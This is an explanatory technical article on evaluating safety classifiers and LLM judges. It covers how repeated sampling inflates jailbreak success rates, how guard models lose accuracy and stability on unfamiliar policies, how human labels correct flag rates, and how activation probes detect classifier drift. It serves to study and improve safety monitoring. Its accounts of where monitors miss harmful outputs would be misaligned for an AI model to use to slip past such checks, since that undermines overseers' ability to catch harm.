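They found a breach of conceptual coherence in a published comparison that gave one method a success rate of 89% and its rival 31%. The first method produced 392 responses to each request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while the rival produced only one. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of 392 is harmful is

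$$1-(1-0.01)^{392} \approx 0.98$$

To measure the effect of repetition alone, researchers sent 160 requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, without any attack. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The study that supplied the requests had reported 31% for a single attempt, although it used a different judge.

Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to raise a false alarm. If a judge has a specificity of 99%, and a chatbot gives 100 harmless responses to the same request, the judge will flag at least one of them 63% of the time. An attack could therefore look successful merely because it involves many attempts. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the most attempts had the highest measured success rate. After the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flags that people had confirmed, that attack had the lowest.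 Their correction removes false alarms but doesn't add back the harmful responses that the judge missed.

Changing the number of answers sampled per request can also distort a comparison between two chatbots. If last year's test took one answer per request, and this year's takes five and counts a request as flagged when the judge flags any of them, the flag rate will probably rise even if the chatbot, the judge and the requests are the same.

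### WildGuard on unfamiliar rules

New inputs can change a classifier's stability as well as its accuracy. Hoover and colleagues tested guard models on DynaBench, 543 conversations they wrote with the help of language models. Each conversation comes with its own policy, such as a rule that a company's chatbot must not offer discounts. The guard model has to decide whether the chatbot broke the policy.

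The table compares F1 scores on DynaBench, over six runs, with those on WildGuardTest, over three:

| Guard model | WildGuardTest, F1 | Standard deviation | DynaBench, F1 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 74.2 | 0.43 | 20.9 | 18.59 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 69.9 | 1.41 | 13.1 | 5.70 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 78.4 | 0.56 | 22.0 | 1.80 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 80.8 | 0.07 | 73.1 | 0.41 |

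An evaluator who tested WildGuard only on its own benchmark would expect a rerun to score within about a point of the first run. But on DynaBench, three runs scoring near 4 and three scoring near 38 would produce the mean and standard deviation in the table.

The prompt may have contributed. WildGuard was trained to judge whether a response is harmful, but the prompt that Hoover and colleagues used asks whether the response violates a policy included in the prompt. The decoding settings may also have contributed. Hoover and colleagues used the settings recommended in each model's documentation, or a temperature of 0.6 if there were none, but this does not establish which settings they used for WildGuard.

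Sampling alone would probably not cause such large swings, because random changes in single verdicts mostly cancel out over 543 conversations. Suppose half the conversations contain a violation, and WildGuard has an independent 12% chance of flagging each of those and never raises a false alarm. Its F1 would average about 21, as in the table, but the standard deviation would be only about 3 points. A standard deviation of 18.59 suggests that something changed many verdicts in the same run, such as a group of outputs that the parser couldn't read.

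GuardReasoner-8B's F1 fell from 78.4 to 22.0 on the new inputs, but varied by less than two points between runs. It would have passed a check that tested only whether those scores were repeatable, even though it missed or misjudged most violations.

The best settings can change with the inputs too. On six safety benchmarks, GuardReasoner-8B averaged 81.5 when it wrote out its reasoning and 75.1 when it didn't. But on DynaBench, it scored 22.0 with reasoning and 51.1 without. An evaluator who chose the setting based on the six benchmarks would have chosen the worse one for DynaBench.

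DynaBench is an extreme case because it includes rules unrelated to harm, such as a ban on discounts. The models that did badly had been trained on fixed categories of harm, while DynaGuard-8B had been trained on custom policies similar to DynaBench's. New prompts from the same chatbot's users would normally differ much less from the old ones.

### Labelling a sample of the new inputs

The direct way to test the fifth premise is to have people label some of the new inputs. Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* before comparing seven image generators. Two people independently labelled 400 randomly chosen images as safe or unsafe, then discussed their disagreements. Their initial labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.786, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

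The team then ran three image checkers on the same 400 images. SD Safety Checker agreed with the human labels on 59.0% of them, Unsafe Diffusion on 73.5% and the Moderation API on 89.2%. The team used the Moderation API for their main results, but without the human labels they would have had no good reason to prefer it.

Agreement alone isn't enough to correct a flag rate. Suppose 30% of the images are unsafe. A checker that never raises a false alarm and catches 64% of the unsafe images agrees with people on 89.2% of all images and flags 19%. A checker that catches every unsafe image but wrongly flags 15.4% of the safe ones agrees with people just as often but flags 41%. The evaluator therefore has to use the labelled sample to calculate both sensitivity and specificity.

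The choice of checker also affected the ranking. On one set of long prompts, the Moderation API gave SD3.5 Large an average unsafe score of 0.280, lower than it gave any of the five newer models. Unsafe Diffusion gave SD3.5 Large 0.383 and Janus, one of the newer models, 0.313. Leng and colleagues report the same overall trend with both checkers, which is true of most of the models but not of these two.

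A low score can mislead even if every verdict is correct. SD3.5 Large often produced garbled images from complicated prompts, and in one test with unsafe prompts, 80% of its output was garbled. The Moderation API labelled almost all garbled images safe, which is reasonable for a meaningless picture but doesn't mean the generator avoids unsafe content. If 80% of a generator's images are garbled and counted as safe, and 10% are unsafe, then half of the intact images are unsafe. People labelling a sample can mark garbled images separately.

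### How many labels, and which texts

In the chatbot example, 200 randomly chosen answers would contain about 20 harmful ones. If the classifier catches 12 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 36% to 81%, which excludes the old value of 90%. Detecting a smaller drop takes far more labels. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80%, the evaluator needs about 85 harmful answers, and therefore about 850 randomly chosen ones.

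The evaluator has to include answers that the classifier passed. If people check only the flagged answers, they find that 57% are harmful, compared with 67% for the old chatbot, but they see none of the 40 harmful answers per 1,000 that the classifier missed. A sample of 200 passed answers would contain about nine harmful ones, compared with about two for the old chatbot. The labellers also shouldn't see the classifier's verdict, since it could influence their own.

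An evaluator comparing two chatbots needs a labelled sample from each. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system and each attack method. Leng and colleagues labelled 400 images from seven generators, or about 57 from each, which is too few to measure the checker's error rates precisely for any one generator.

With new labels in hand, the evaluator could recalculate the sensitivity and specificity and correct the flag rate as before. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected estimate, where *n* is the number of texts the classifier scored, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of labelled harmful and harmless texts:

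$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

Suppose the classifier has scored 10,000 answers, and people have labelled a random 400 of them and found 40 harmful. At a sensitivity of 0.60, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 2.4 percentage points. The share of harmful answers among the 400 has a standard error of only 1.5 points, so the correction is worse than ignoring the classifier. At the old sensitivity of 0.90, the correction would have been slightly better, with a standard error of 1.4 points.

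A method called PPI++ usually makes better use of the same labels. As *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes it, the estimate starts from the human labels and uses the classifier only to adjust for an unrepresentative sample:

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\left(\hat p_{\text{all}} - \hat p_{\text{labelled}}\right)$$

If people find 42 harmful answers among the 400, the starting estimate is 10.5%. If the classifier flags 11% of the 400 but only 10.5% of all 10,000, the sample probably contains slightly too many harmful answers. With a λ of 0.5, the estimate falls to 10.25%. The method chooses λ to minimize the variance, and in this example the standard error would be about 1.3 percentage points. The labeled answers must come from the chatbot under test, so the method doesn't depend on error rates from another system.

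### Estimating errors between labelled samples

People can't label new samples every day, so researchers have looked for ways to detect changes in a classifier's errors. Sandoval and Topcu use probes on the classifier's internal activations to estimate the probability that a verdict is wrong under the operator's own policy. They train separate probes for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts because a wrong "safe" verdict is always a missed harm and a wrong "unsafe" verdict is always a false alarm.

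The system uses the estimates to reverse any verdict that is more likely wrong than right. Across three classifiers and two datasets, this caught 29% to 81% of the unsafe items that the classifier had missed. The system also counts how often the probes indicate a likely error, and raises an alarm when the count stays above its normal level.

To test the alarm, Sandoval and Topcu mixed ten categories of harm that the probes hadn't been trained on into ordinary traffic, one at a time. The share of new items rose gradually from zero to 30%. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, typically when new items made up 11.5% of traffic, but it also went off in 14 of 90 runs without any new items. A standard test for changes in the distribution of the classifier's scores also detected the new items in all 100 runs. It reacted slightly later, at 13.4%, but gave no false alarms, so it may be the better choice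 for an evaluator who only wants to know when to label more texts.

The probes can't replace human labels, because they have the same weakness as the classifier. Their estimates are reliable only if the probes are calibrated to current traffic, and confirming that takes new labels. After an alarm, the system retrained the probes using 300 new labels at a time. This restored the earlier performance in 79 of 100 cases, typically after 600 labels, including those for the final check. When the researchers added several categories one after another, the alarm failed to go off for two of the later ones.

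The reference labels came from GPT-5 Nano, which applied a written policy and agreed well but not perfectly with the datasets' human labels. The traffic changes were simulated, and all the texts were in English. The probes also need access to the classifier's internal activations, which a hosted API doesn't provide. Using only the classifier's scores catches far fewer of the texts it wrongly passes, because it often gives those texts confident scores.

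### Wrong verdicts and disputed definitions

Some disagreements with a classifier aren't errors. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at 160 supposedly harmful requests from a published study. Of the ten about political activities, they considered one a clear breach of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. A chatbot that answered all ten would have an unsafe rate of 10% if only the clear breach counts, 80% if the borderline requests count too, and 100% if all ten do. Rerunning the judge would reproduce whichever figure its prompt implies.

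Teams also define harmful responses differently. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a response as harmful if the chatbot tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave wouldn't work. A team that wants to know how dangerous a chatbot is in practice might call the same response harmless. Both teams could apply their rules perfectly and report very different rates of harmful responses.

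Sandoval and Topcu added a clause to their policy that makes agreeing to help with a harmful request a violation, even if the response contains nothing harmful. On PKU-SafeRLHF, two classifiers not trained on this rule caught these violations at a rate about 12 percentage points lower than other violations. WildGuard, whose training covers the rule, caught 91%. If the operator removed the clause, the two classifiers' misses on these responses would become correct verdicts.

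The evaluator can tell the two kinds of disagreement apart by having two people independently apply a written policy to the same texts. If both disagree with the classifier, it has probably made an error. If they disagree with each other because they read the policy differently, the policy is ambiguous for that text. Suppose they label 400 texts, agree that 34 are harmful, and read the policy differently on another 20. The unsafe rate is then between 8.5% and 13.5%, and labelling more texts under the same policy won't remove the ambiguity. The evaluator can report both figures or ask the policy's owner to make it more specific.

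A clear definition can still be a bad one. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a rule that a response is unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus". A classifier could apply that rule perfectly, and its score would still have nothing to do with safety. Gautam and colleagues make a similar distinction for their own tool. Their tests on models with known differences support what they call instrumental validity, meaning that the score is stable and changes with the model's behavior. They leave construct validity, or whether the score reflects safety in Norwegian public services, to experts in the field.

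### Why run the baseline check at all

A classifier can pass every check and still give a misleading score, so for some purposes it is better to skip the checks and spend the time labelling new inputs. For example, an evaluator who only wants to know what share of a chatbot's answers are harmful can label 400 of them and doesn't need a classifier.

Suppose the evaluator wants to know why the flag rate fell from 13.5% to 10.5%. The chatbot may have become safer, or the classifier may be missing more harm. The threshold, the template or the hosted model may also have changed. The evaluator labels 200 new answers and finds that the classifier catches only 12 of the 20 harmful ones. A safer chatbot is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the labels don't show whether the classifier has trouble only with the new answers or would now miss harmful old ones too.

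Rerunning the old answers helps distinguish between those explanations and usually costs little. If the classifier again flags 13.5% of them, with the same verdict on every item, then a changed threshold or a missing category in the template is unlikely, and the evaluator can focus on how the new answers differ. If it flags only 10.5% of the old answers, the evaluator should repair the pipeline before paying anyone to label more text, because the labels would measure the faulty pipeline's error rates.

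A sensitivity of 0.60 measured in March is useful in April only if the classifier is the same and the inputs are still similar. Rerunning the classifier in April on the answers already labelled tests whether it has changed, and reuses the existing labels. To test whether the inputs are still similar, the evaluator can label a small new sample.

Some faults affect only the new inputs, so the rerun can't rule them out. If a length limit cuts off the end of long answers, and all the old answers were short, the rerun will still match the baseline scores. In the labelled sample, most of the harmful content the classifier missed would then be near the end of long answers. The evaluator could confirm the cause by raising the limit and scoring those answers again.
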